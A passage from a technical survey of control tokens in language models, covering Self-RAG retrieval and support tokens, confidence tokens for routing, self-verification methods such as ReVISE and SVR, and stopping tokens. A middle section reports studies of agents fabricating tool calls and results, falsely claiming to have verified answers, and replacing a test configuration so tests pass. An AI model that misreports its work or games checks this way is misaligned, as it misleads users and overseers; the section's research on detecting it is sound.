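To avoid paying for GPT-4 to label everything, the researchers trained a critic, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, to reproduce its labels. On examples held back from training, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels, 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. Agreement was above 90% for only two of the four types, although the paper's main text says "most". If the critic's errors are independent of GPT-4's, GPT-4's label is right and the critic reproduces it in about 0.90 × 0.935 = 84% of support cases. This estimate is uncertain because the 0.90 comes from agreement on 18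 labels out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

The critic labelled about 146,000 existing pairs of requests and responses. Where it labelled a sentence as needing a document, a search system fetched passages and the critic rated each one for relevance and support. Software then inserted one passage into the response along with its labels, choosing one that was relevant and at least partly supported the sentence if there was one. The final model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, learned to predict both the response and the labels. The training loss excluded the inserted passages because the model didn't need to learn to write them. After training, the final model generates the label tokens itself, without the critic.

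The responses in this training data existed before the passages were found, so the support label means only that the critic judged a sentence to match a passage. It doesn't mean that whoever wrote the sentence had consulted the passage.

### Choosing between passages

Self-RAG writes one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, the software calculates

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

for the retrieve token and fetches passages if the result exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 on most tests. The model then handles each passage separately. It emits a relevance token, writes a candidate sentence, and emits the support and usefulness tokens. The software gives each candidate a score:

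score = p(sentence) + w₁ · relevance + w₂ · support + w₃ · usefulness

relevance = p(relevant) / (p(relevant) + p(irrelevant))

support = (p(fully) + ½ · p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(not at all))

Ratings of 1 to 5 count as −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and usefulness is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each rating. By default, relevance and support each have a weight of 1, and usefulness has a weight of ½.

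Suppose two candidates each have a relevance of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.75. Candidate A has a sentence probability of 0.2, and its support probabilities are 0.6 for "fully", 0.3 for "partially" and 0.1 for "not at all", which makes its support 0.75. Its score is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 2.225. Candidate B has a higher sentence probability, 0.5, but its support probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its support is 0.4. Its score is 2.175, and A wins narrowly. Without the support term, B would have won by 1.775 to 1.475.

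The software keeps the two best candidates, continues each with another sentence, and finally returns the response with the best score. An operator who cares most about citations can raise w₂ without retraining the model.

The score only ranks candidates, so if all five are bad, the software still chooses the best of them. Asai and colleagues offer a stricter option, in which the software discards any candidate marked as having no support. Choosing the highest support score also favors candidates whose support the model has overestimated, so the token could be less accurate on the sentences that people see than on all the candidates the model writes.

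### What the results show about the tokens

The scores below belong to 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced all of these. They are still useful for comparing Self-RAG with a version of Llama 2 that had the same training responses but no tokens and no passages in training:

| Test | ChatGPT with retrieval | Llama 2 7B with retrieval, no tokens | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
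| PopQA (rare facts) | 50.8% | 48.7% | 54.9% | 55.8% |
| TriviaQA | 65.7% | 57.3% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 54.7% | 64.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 75.3% | 65.8% | 67.3% | 73.1% |
| ASQA, citation precision | 65.1% | 5.0% | 66.9% | 70.3% |

Citation precision measures how well the cited passages support the claims in a long answer. It rose from 5.0% to 66.9%, but the model without tokens was not trained to cite passages, so some of the gap may come from format. The abstract also lists reasoning among the areas where Self-RAG beat ChatGPT, although ChatGPT scored higher on ARC-Challenge. Without retrieval, ChatGPT also scored higher on TriviaQA, with 74.3%.

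Asai and colleagues trained smaller versions on 50,000 examples to find out which parts mattered. Accuracy fell considerably when they trained without retrieved passages, and also when they trained without the critic's tokens. The version without tokens always received only the top-ranked passage, so this comparison removed the choice of passage as well as the tokens. In a narrower test, they kept the trained model unchanged and removed only the support term from the score. Citation results on ASQA got worse, which is better evidence that the support token's probabilities carry information. Raising the weight on support improved citation precision but reduced fluency.

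None of this directly measures how often the token is right. To check that, the researchers asked people to inspect 50 samples from PopQA and a biography-writing test, and the annotators mostly agreed with the relevance and support tokens.

One published mistake came from the question "Who is the author of The Lie?" The search system fetched a passage about a different book, *Lying* by Sam Harris. The model named Harris as the author and marked the sentence as fully supported.

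A correct token can also mislead. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the model correctly marked the opening sentence as fully supported. It then added two sentences with no support token, stating that Bodrov was born in Moscow and is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers, neither of which was in the passage. The annotators scored the support token as correct, but a reader could easily assume that it covered the whole paragraph.

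Another output looks doubtful, though the paper presents it as a success. The model wrote that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest "made Sunday the seventh day of the week" and marked this claim as fully supported. The passage, as printed in the paper, mentions the adoption but not Sunday becoming the seventh day.

The token does catch some errors. In a biography of the banker Rory Tapner, the model wrote that he had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its own sentence as contradictory. Software could then have removed the sentence.

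Self-RAG also depends heavily on its sources. Only 2% of its correct answers to trivia questions were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15 to 20% for three other models. This makes its answers easier to trace, but it also leaves the model vulnerable to gaps and mistakes in what it retrieves. For PopQA, the researchers had to replace a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from December 2020 because the older copy sometimes lacked the relevant article.

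### Retests and successors

*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) tested Self-RAG on MALT, a set of facts about obscure people, places and organisations. Self-RAG gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time. The paper's own method, which searches for several phrasings of each relation, reached 58.6% with Llama 2 7B and no fine-tuning. The comparison isn't quite equal, because this method uses GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, to summarize the passages before Llama 2 reads them. Still, Llama 2 7B got only 13.6% without documents, so most of the benefit was available without training a model to emit control tokens.

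*Token-Guard* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that Self-RAG's performance drops sharply when retrieval becomes unreliable. One would expect this from a system that rarely answers from memory.

*Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (2025) extends the design to knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, with tokens for relevance, rationality and utility. Its labels again come from instructions to judge a piece of text. A relation is labeled "fully relevant" if it bears directly on the query or can answer it with the help of earlier sentences.

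The two retests score answers rather than the accuracy of the support token, so the 2023 check of 50 samples is still the most direct evidence about it. A better test would have people label how well passages support several hundred sentences, and compute the AUROC of the "fully supported" probability against those labels. It should include passages on a similar topic that don't answer the question, since *The Lie* shows that these can easily mislead the model.

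### Claimed checks that never took place

In Self-RAG, software fetches the passages, so at least the retrieval does happen. But an agent, a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line, can write that it ran a test or read a page when it did neither.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measured how often 13 models fabricated tool use in runs where they reached a wrong answer. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. These are shares of failed runs, so the rates over all runs could be very different. The models are also old for 2026.

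The harness, the software connecting the models to their tools, partly caused these failures. Proprietary models accounted for 469 of the runs that gave a wrong answer without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model requested a tool and then wrote a final answer in the same response. The harness didn't stop the model after the request and gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the run before the tool could start. The answer contained the result the model had expected from the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

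A model can also make a real tool call and then invent the result. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items in which the model had to call a tool and the tool always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or if it declined by citing an invented policy or limitation. With instructions like those of a deployed product, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, compared with 24.7% with the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. None of the nine frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do if a tool failed.

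Sethi and Kenzhebayev's most effective remedy closely resembles a control token. One added sentence required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. Of 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. They conclude that the models lacked a named way to report failure. The status line's position before the answer may also matter. But every call in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would also do well, and the benchmark doesn't test how the line would perform after a successful call.

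An agent can convincingly claim to have verified an answer when it hasn't. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. In one run, which the benchmark gave full credit, the agent fetched an article listing works of art but received only the introduction, with no entries from the list. It still placed an artwork at number 17, wrote that "The article states it directly" and declared "I've got everything verified now". It also added a gallery number that the fetched text didn't support.

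The auditors counted this as an unearned pass but not as deliberate cheating, because they had no evidence that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grading. They described it as skipped verification and likely fabrication. Someone who read only the agent's final statement would have had little reason to doubt it.

Together, these studies don't establish a general rate of false verification claims. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which examines coding agents built on eight models, states that it does not give one because most of the positive claims in its data remain unaudited or unresolved.

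### What a tool record can settle

When an agent requests a command, the harness can record the command, the time and the output, so a command the agent never requested has no entry. The probability of a "checked" token, by contrast, depends on the text so far and on what the model learned in training. If "all tests pass" usually came at the end of competent work in the training data, the model can assign the phrase a high probability at the end of similar work, whether or not it ran the tests. The token can be good evidence if someone has measured its accuracy, but it can't prove that a particular run took place.

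Suppose an agent uses a token to mark a bug fix as tested. Software can search the harness's record for a test command, confirm that it came after the last change to the code, and read how many tests passed. If there is no such command, the agent didn't run the tests through that harness. An operator could also block the token, by setting its logit very low, until the record contains a suitable run. This would prevent the model from using the token for a test that never ran, although the model could still make the same false claim in ordinary words.

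Records can also show that an agent's claim is true. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on tasks split into steps. A program could read the tool calls of two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and found that they had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. Any claim by these two agents to have run the tests was therefore true on these tasks. This makes it hard to argue that agents in general skip their checks, though one study of two products can't rule out the behavior elsewhere.

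Running the tests didn't guarantee that the work was finished. The same study confirmed some cases in which an agent claimed completion but passed none of the tests the researchers had hidden from it. In one, Codex CLI claimed completion, then reported in the same message that its own tests were failing because a package was missing.

A passing test can also be misleading. *Knowing When to Stop* describes an agent that replaced the tests' configuration file so that they could run against substitute code. Such a run can leave a genuine record of passing tests without showing that the original program works. To detect this, a monitor must compare the files as well as look for the test command.

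People may disagree about what even a full record shows. Two members of the Scale AI team that audited benchmark passes independently judged 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. Luo and colleagues based their repairs on the recorded actions and outputs rather than the agents' explanations.

Some checks leave no tool record. A model can reread a proof for mistakes without a tool, so the harness can log only the model's text.

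## A model's verdict on its own answer

If a model rereads its own solution without using a tool and marks it as right, nothing outside the model supports the mark. To find out how far to trust such marks, someone has to check many answers marked as right against an answer key and count how many are correct. The result depends on how hard the questions are.

### How difficulty changes what a mark means

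Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and puts a verification token on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. That makes 630 + 90 = 720 marked answers, of which 87.5% are right. *S²R* (2025), a paper on a method for training models to check and correct themselves, calls this share "correct precision".

Suppose the same model gets 1,000 harder questions and answers only 400 correctly, while the token still marks 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It marks 360 + 180 = 540 answers, and one in three of them is wrong, compared with one in eight on the easier questions. The token still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.8 in both cases.

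The mark multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.3 = 3. On the easier questions it raises them from 7:3 to 7:1, and on the harder ones from 2:3 to 2:1. An operator who measures 87.5% on one set of questions therefore can't assume the same figure for another set, even if the token works equally well on both. The 90% and 30% rates can also get worse as questions get harder.

### Self-REF: a confidence token after the answer

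In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to follow each answer with a "confident" or an "unconfident" token. To make the training data, their method, Self-REF, checks the model's own answers against an answer key and adds the confident token after right answers and the unconfident token after wrong ones. The loss leaves out the words of the wrong answers, so the model learns to predict "unconfident" after a wrong answer without learning to write that answer.

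Software turns the two probabilities into a score in the same way as for Self-RAG's retrieve token:

score = p(confident) / (p(confident) + p(unconfident))

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. This can be higher than the probability that the answer is right, because the method allows the trainer to drop some of the wrong answers from the training data. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 similar questions right. If the trainer keeps only half of the 40 wrong answers, 60 of the remaining 80 labels are "confident", and training pulls the score towards 0.75 instead of 0.6.

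Chuang and colleagues used the score for routing. The small model kept the questions on which its score was above a threshold and passed the rest to Llama-3-70B, a larger model. They compared the token with a confidence number that the model states when asked, the probability of "yes" when asked whether it is confident, and the probability of the answer's own tokens, before and after fine-tuning. This table gives the smallest share of questions that Llama-3-8B had to pass on for the pair to match the larger model's accuracy:

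| Source of the score | MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (word problems) | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| "Yes" probability | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer probability | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Answer probability, fine-tuned | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because fine-tuning also taught the small model material like that in the tests, which the large model was not trained on. The token's lead over that row is large on three of the tests and small on GSM8K. Stated confidence also clusters around a few values, so a threshold can't divide the questions finely.

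The token was less useful on unfamiliar questions. After training on OpenBookQA, Llama-3-8B had to hand off 70% of MMLU questions, compared with 39% after training on MMLU itself. Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight, which fits their other model, Mistral-7B, where the share rose only from 70% to 75%, but not Llama-3-8B, where it nearly doubled.

They also tested whether the score could be used to decide when a model should abstain. They removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and OpenBookQA, so any choice the model made on them was wrong. The models had not been trained on such questions. When each score was set to wrongly reject the same share of intact questions, the token's score detected more of the altered ones than the other scores did, for both models and both tests. This is encouraging, but a question with no right option may be easier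 to detect than an ordinary question that the model gets wrong.

The token doesn't catch every error. Llama-3-8B wrongly answered that female catheters are longer than male ones, but it marked the answer as unconfident, so the software passed the question on. It also marked a wrong answer about a computer processor as confident, and software would have returned that answer to the user.

### The Brier score

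AUROC measures only the order of the confidence scores, while the Brier score also measures how accurate their values are. It is the average of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is the confidence the model outputs and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

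The score favors honest confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of stating c is

p · (1 − c)² + (1 − p) · c²

which is lowest at c = p. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating 1 costs 0.30.

On Llama-3-8B, the Self-REF token had a better Brier score than stated confidence on three of the four tests, but a worse one than the fine-tuned answer probabilities on all four. The token could still route better, because routing depends only on which answers score lowest. On GSM8K, its published Brier score is 0.400 and its expected calibration error is only 0.019. Under the usual definitions, the Brier score can't be much above 0.25 when calibration error is that low, so Chuang and colleagues may have calculated one of these figures differently.

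### ReVISE: end or refine

A verdict can also determine what the model does next. In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to finish each solution with either the ordinary end token or a "refine" token. After "refine", the model writes a second solution with the first still in its context. The end token therefore both stops the output and signals that the model judges its answer correct.

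In one example, a shop raises the price of carrots each year by 5% of the original $120, and the question asks for the price after three years. The model added the increase only twice and answered $132. It then emitted "refine", added the third year's increase and got the correct answer, $138.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and checked them against the answer key. The model learned to prefer the end token after a correct solution and "refine" after a wrong one. They trained it with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred continuation relative to a rejected one, and with ordinary imitation of the preferred continuation.

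The second stage starts with the model from the first and trains it on what to write after "refine". The training pairs for correct solutions stay the same. After a wrong solution, the preferred continuation is now "refine" followed by the reference solution, and the rejected one is the end token. The one-billion-parameter model solved 28.1% of GSM8K after both stages, compared with 22.6% when the researchers trained both skills at once. The AUROC of its choice between the two tokens was also higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. The second stage slightly reduced the AUROC reached in the first, so learning to correct answers seems to have interfered a little with learning to judge them.

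Lee and colleagues found that the model was more accurate when it continued after "refine" than when it stopped there or discarded its first solution and started again. But the restarts used random sampling, while ReVISE always took the most likely token, so the comparison with restarts doesn't show that the model learned from its first attempt.

### Repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

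The ReVISE comparison gives a net effect, which doesn't reveal how many wrong answers the model repaired or how many right ones it spoiled. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates separately for models that revised their answers without a tool or any new information. If a is the share of first answers that are right,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · repair rate − a · damage rate

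Two of Zhang's results show why a matters:

| Model and test | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. The smaller model's starting score is suspiciously low for GSM8K, so some of its corrections may have been to badly formatted or unfinished answers.

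In Self-Refine, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, on maths problems, this method corrected 17.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.5% of the right ones wrong.

None of these rates are for ReVISE, which revises an answer only after "refine", so it can spoil only the right answers it chooses to refine. If the model chose the end token for 90% of its right answers, it could spoil at most the other 10%. But it also cannot repair any wrong answer that it ends on.

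### Self-Verifying Refinement

In *SVR* (Self-Verifying Refinement), Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, to follow each solution with a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model writes both in ordinary text in a fixed format, without new vocabulary entries, but software acts on them as it would on a control token.

The software returns the answer if the verdict is "correct", the confidence is at least 0.85 and the response did not hit its length limit. Otherwise, the model gets another turn, up to ten. The new prompt contains the question, a shortened copy of the last solution and the verdict. If the verdict was "correct" but the confidence was too low, the prompt includes an instruction to rework the step most likely to be wrong. If the verdict was "incorrect" or "unsure", the instruction is to find the error.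 This rule chooses between complete solutions, unlike early exit from reasoning.

In training, the model always takes three turns and learns by reinforcement learning. Part of the reward is for solving the problem and for not spoiling right answers. The part for self-assessment is

0.5 · [1 − (c − y)²]

plus one of these adjustments:

| Verdict | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.3 · c | −0.8 · c |
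| Incorrect | 0 | +0.2 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0 |

The formula in the first line is the Brier term, reversed so that higher is better. Calling a wrong answer "correct" with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.095 − 0.72 = −0.625, while the same verdict and confidence on a right answer score 0.495 + 0.27 = 0.765.

The adjustments mean that the best confidence to state is no longer the probability of being right. If the model says "correct" about an answer with probability p, its expected reward is highest at

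c = 2.1p − 0.8

limited to the range from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 it should state 0.25, and at p = 0.9 it should state 1. A threshold of 0.85 would then correspond to an answer with about a 79% chance of being right. This makes sense for a stopping signal, because accepting a wrong answer does more harm than checking a right one again. But a person who reads the number as a probability could be misled, even if training works perfectly.

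Across seven maths tests, the model averaged 56.3% accuracy and 2.99 turns per question. The original model scored 42.0%, and the best rival that also revised its answers without an answer key scored 48.8%. Another comparison system received feedback after every turn on whether its answer was right, but had to take all ten turns, and scored 51.9%.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and software picks the most common answer. Ten votes reached 56.4% with about 17,500 tokens per question, while Self-Verifying Refinement used about 8,560. Five votes used about as many tokens as Self-Verifying Refinement but reached only 52.9%.

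The tie with ten votes may be partly luck. At the nine other thresholds Chen and colleagues tried, accuracy was between 51.9% and 54.2%. The average number of turns also fell from 2.99 to 2.85 when they raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65. If the model gave the same responses each time, a stricter threshold could only delay stopping, so the responses must vary randomly between runs. Two more training runs with the threshold at 0.85 reached 55.1% and 55.5%, which suggests most of the gain is real.

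Much of the gain comes from not revising answers that are already right. When the researchers made the trained model take a second turn on every question, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.8% to 68.2%. Over ten forced turns, it found the right answer at some point on 92.5% of the problems, but only 73.6% of its final answers were right.

The separate tests show how much the meaning of a verdict can vary. The third column is calculated from the published rates of early stopping and of stopping on a wrong answer:

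| Test | Stopped before turn ten | Right when stopped | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 89.7% | 93.5% | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 100% | 81.3% | 0.51 |
| MATH-500 | 90.8% | 74.4% | 0.65 |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 85.0% | 64.7% | 0.67 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 80.1% | 52.1% | 0.67 |
| MinervaMath | 98.2% | 45.7% | 0.54 |
| AIME 2026 (hard competition maths) | 60.0% | 33.3% | 0.75 |

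AIME resembles the harder case in the worked example. The confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better than on any other test except Countdown, but two thirds of the answers the model accepted were wrong because it could solve so few of the problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough. On MinervaMath, the difficulty of the problems and the weak AUROC both contributed to the wrong answers the model accepted. On both tests, accepted answers were right far less often than the 79% that the reward was designed to encourage.

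The average Brier score over the seven tests was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 0.5. Removing the whole self-assessment reward worsened the score only to 0.288 and reduced accuracy to 52.8%. The reward helped, but the model could already do much of the self-assessment without it.

### Can a model see an error it has just made?

A model checks its answer with the same parameters that produced it. If it has learned a false rule of algebra, it may use the rule in its solution and accept it again when checking. A self-check could then catch slips, such as leaving out the third year when calculating price rises, but not mistakes that come from what the model has learned.

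One of Zhang's tests shows how bad an untrained check can be. OLMo-3-7B had to decide whether to keep or change each of its GSM8K answers. The software kept all 1,301 usable answers, 869 because the model said "keep" and 432 by default. Only 533 of the 1,301 were right, so the model explicitly said "keep" for at least 336 wrong answers.

Training improves on this. ReVISE reached an AUROC of 0.76, where chance is about 0.5. But a token can score above chance without detecting any particular error, because it might only reflect that the model often gets that kind of question wrong. This is enough for routing, where a warning about the question is useful, but not for telling a good solution from a bad one.

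A better test is to compare different answers to the same question, so that difficulty is held constant. Lee and colleagues did something close to this when they weighted votes by the probability of the end token. With eight answers per question, weighted voting solved 33.9% of GSM8K and ordinary voting solved 33.2%, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,319. Voting already removes many errors, which leaves less for the token to add, but the result suggests that the token's probability carried only a little information about the individual answer.

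The results of Self-Verifying Refinement suggest that the reliability of a model's verdict depends on the kind of check the task requires. In a Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by writing 3 × (7 + 1) = 24. Finding the expression can take a long search, but checking it takes one short calculation, so a model that failed at the search can still detect that its result is wrong. Checking the answer to a word problem often repeats the reasoning that produced it, including any misreading of the question. This may be why the AUROC was 0.82 on Countdown but 0.51, almost exactly chance, on the word problems in GSM8K. There, the model accepted nearly every first answer, so always emitting the "correct" token would have worked about as well. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers trained a separate model for each test and used almost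 seven times as many examples for Countdown.

Other evidence suggests that models can fix more errors than they find. Zhang notes that, as Tyen and colleagues showed in 2024, a model that can correct an error once it knows the location can't necessarily find the error itself. *BiVerify* (2026) compares ways of checking the same set of maths answers, 647 of which were wrong. The models repaired 9.4% of the wrong answers with ProgCo, which checks answers with programs, and 40.3% with BiVerify, which combines forward and backward checks. With either method, they made about 4% of the right answers wrong. The models could therefore repair at least 200 of the answers that stayed wrong under ProgCo when they had a better check.

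## Deciding when to stop, and when to take text back

ReVISE's end token reflects the model's judgment of its answer, but most stopping tokens don't. Their meaning depends on what the model is stopping.

Suppose someone asks an assistant how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened. The assistant needs to find out that the architect, Jørn Utzon, was born in April 1918 and that the building opened in October 1973. It can stop searching once it has both dates, stop reasoning once it has worked out that he was 55, and end its message after the sentence that gives his age. If it confuses his age with the year of the opening and begins to write that he was 73, it should abandon the sentence and start again.

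Each kind of mistake does different damage. The assistant can't work out the right age without the opening date, however much it reasons. If it has both dates but reasons too little, it may get the subtraction wrong. A message that stops mid-sentence is a nuisance, but the reader can see the problem. If the assistant fails to abandon a wrong sentence, that sentence stays in its context and affects everything it writes afterwards.

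### Ending a message

Trainers put an end-of-sequence token after the last word of each training text, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. When the model emits it, the software stops generating text.

If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of at least 1% at every step, a randomly sampled text is certain to end eventually. The chance that it is still running after n tokens is at most 0.99ⁿ, or about 0.00004 after 1,000 tokens. But software often samples from only the most likely tokens. If it considers only the top ten and the end-of-sequence token always ranks eleventh, the text never ends.

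In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that generation can go on forever with several standard ways of choosing tokens, including always taking the most likely one. Their proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Their remedies included keeping the end-of-sequence token among the candidates at every step, and building the network so that the token's probability could only rise towards 1. Software can also impose a maximum length, which guarantees an end but may cut the text off in the middle.

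In the same year, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues found that training networks to predict the end-of-sequence token can make them worse at handling outputs longer than those in training. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), they trained some networks with the token and others without it, then made all of them write outputs of exactly the right length. On a task of closing brackets, the networks trained without the token handled sequences ten times as long as any in training. On SCAN, which tests turning simple commands into sequences of actions, they outperformed the other networks by 40% when the outputs were longer than in training.

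The networks that predicted the end-of-sequence token had learned to track their position in the sequence, which didn't carry over to longer sequences, or they got stuck once that token became their most likely prediction. Leaving the token out is impractical because something else then has to supply the right length. But the result shows that training a stopping token can change what a model writes as well as when it stops.

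### Making a model reason for longer

Reasoning models emit an end-of-thinking token before they answer, and software can override it. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this with a method they called budget forcing. The software replaced the token with "Wait" so that the model kept reasoning, and inserted the token if the model reached its budget. Budget forcing raised their model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

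Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether a trained token would work better than "Wait". They froze three reasoning models and trained only the list of numbers that represents the new token, starting from the numbers for "Wait". In reinforcement learning, a response earned one point for a correct answer and one for putting the answer in the required format. The software inserted the token once per response in training, and up to three times in the tests below:

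| Model and test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

The learned token helped most on the easier problems and did little for the two Qwen models on AIME. In one example, a farmer sells 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen. The smallest model was about to answer that he makes $7,938 a week. After the software inserted the token, the model wrote "no, let me try that again" and got the correct answer, $294.

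Extra reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. With the smallest model on GSM8K, compared with the unforced model, the learned token corrected a wrong answer in 7% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 2%. On AIME 2024 both figures were 9%, so there was no net gain.

Much of the gain measured by a simpler evaluation came from formatting. When a program counted only answers in the required format, the smallest model's GSM8K score rose from 66.0% without forcing to 80.9% with the learned token, a gain of almost 15 points. When a second model also graded the answers that the program couldn't read, the gain was less than 6 points. The learned token had raised the share of answers in the right format from 83% to 96%, which the reward encouraged. With "Wait", that share fell to 77%, so the simpler evaluation made "Wait" look harmful even though it had improved the answers.

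The learned token also made the smallest model reason for longer than "Wait" did, so some of its advantage may come from length alone. Ringel and colleagues argue that the token also improves the reasoning itself. Either way, the results show that these models often emitted the end-of-thinking token when they could still have corrected their answer.

### Stopping sooner: ESTAR

Models also reason for too long. In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) reported that 71% of a model's reasoning traces on MATH-500 had reached their final answer by the halfway point. They trained Qwen3-8B to emit a new stop token once its reasoning has reached the final answer.

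To get the labels, they cut each trace off after every sentence and recorded the model's answer at that point, much as Cui and colleagues did for their stop cue. Where the early answer matched the final one, they inserted the stop token, up to five times per trace. If the final answer was wrong, they added a hint that gave the correct answer, let the model finish from there, and labelled the corrected trace. They then trained the model to imitate these traces.

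In the reinforcement learning that followed, the software prompted the model for an answer at every stop token and cut the trace at the first one that produced the correct answer. Half of the reward depended on correctness, a quarter on stopping early, and a quarter on format. In imitation, the token therefore marks a point where the model's answer matches its final answer, while reinforcement learning gives the most reward when the answer at the token is correct.

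Even after both stages, the stop token is only a proposal. When the model emits one, a separate classifier computes the probability that stopping would leave the answer unchanged. Its inputs include how often the leading answer has changed so far and whether the model's confidence is still rising. The software stops the reasoning only if that probability is at least 0.9. Otherwise, the model continues until it proposes another stop or finishes by itself.

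Wang and colleagues also tested the classifier without the token, which makes it possible to see how much the token added. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens:

| Test | Full reasoning | Classifier alone | Stop token by imitation, with classifier | Both training stages, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medical exams) | 78.1%, 2,732 | 76.8%, 549 | 77.1%, 645 | 77.1%, 388 |
| JAMA (clinical cases) | 57.8%, 2,634 | 56.6%, 419 | 57.2%, 689 | 56.1%, 352 |
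| MATH-500 | 94.0%, 3,962 | 93.2%, 2,019 | 93.4%, 2,401 | 93.8%, 635 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0%, 9,871 | 66.7%, 3,045 | 66.7%, 3,413 | 70.0%, 3,788 |

Averaged over the four tests, the complete system cut reasoning from 4,799 tokens to 1,290 and lost less than a point of accuracy. The classifier alone cut it to about 1,510. After imitation training, the outputs averaged about 1,790 tokens and were slightly more accurate than with the classifier alone. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came on MATH-500, and that result needs caution because the researchers also used MATH-500 to make the imitation data. On AIME, the complete system used more tokens than the classifier alone and solved one more of the 30 problems.

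The published comparison doesn't include a version with the stop token but no classifier, so it can't show whether the model's own choice of stopping points would be good enough. The token does reduce how often the software calls the classifier, which previously ran every few words.

### Stopping sooner without a new token: Settle

In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained the model's existing end-of-thinking token rather than a dedicated stop token. No classifier checks the decision to stop.

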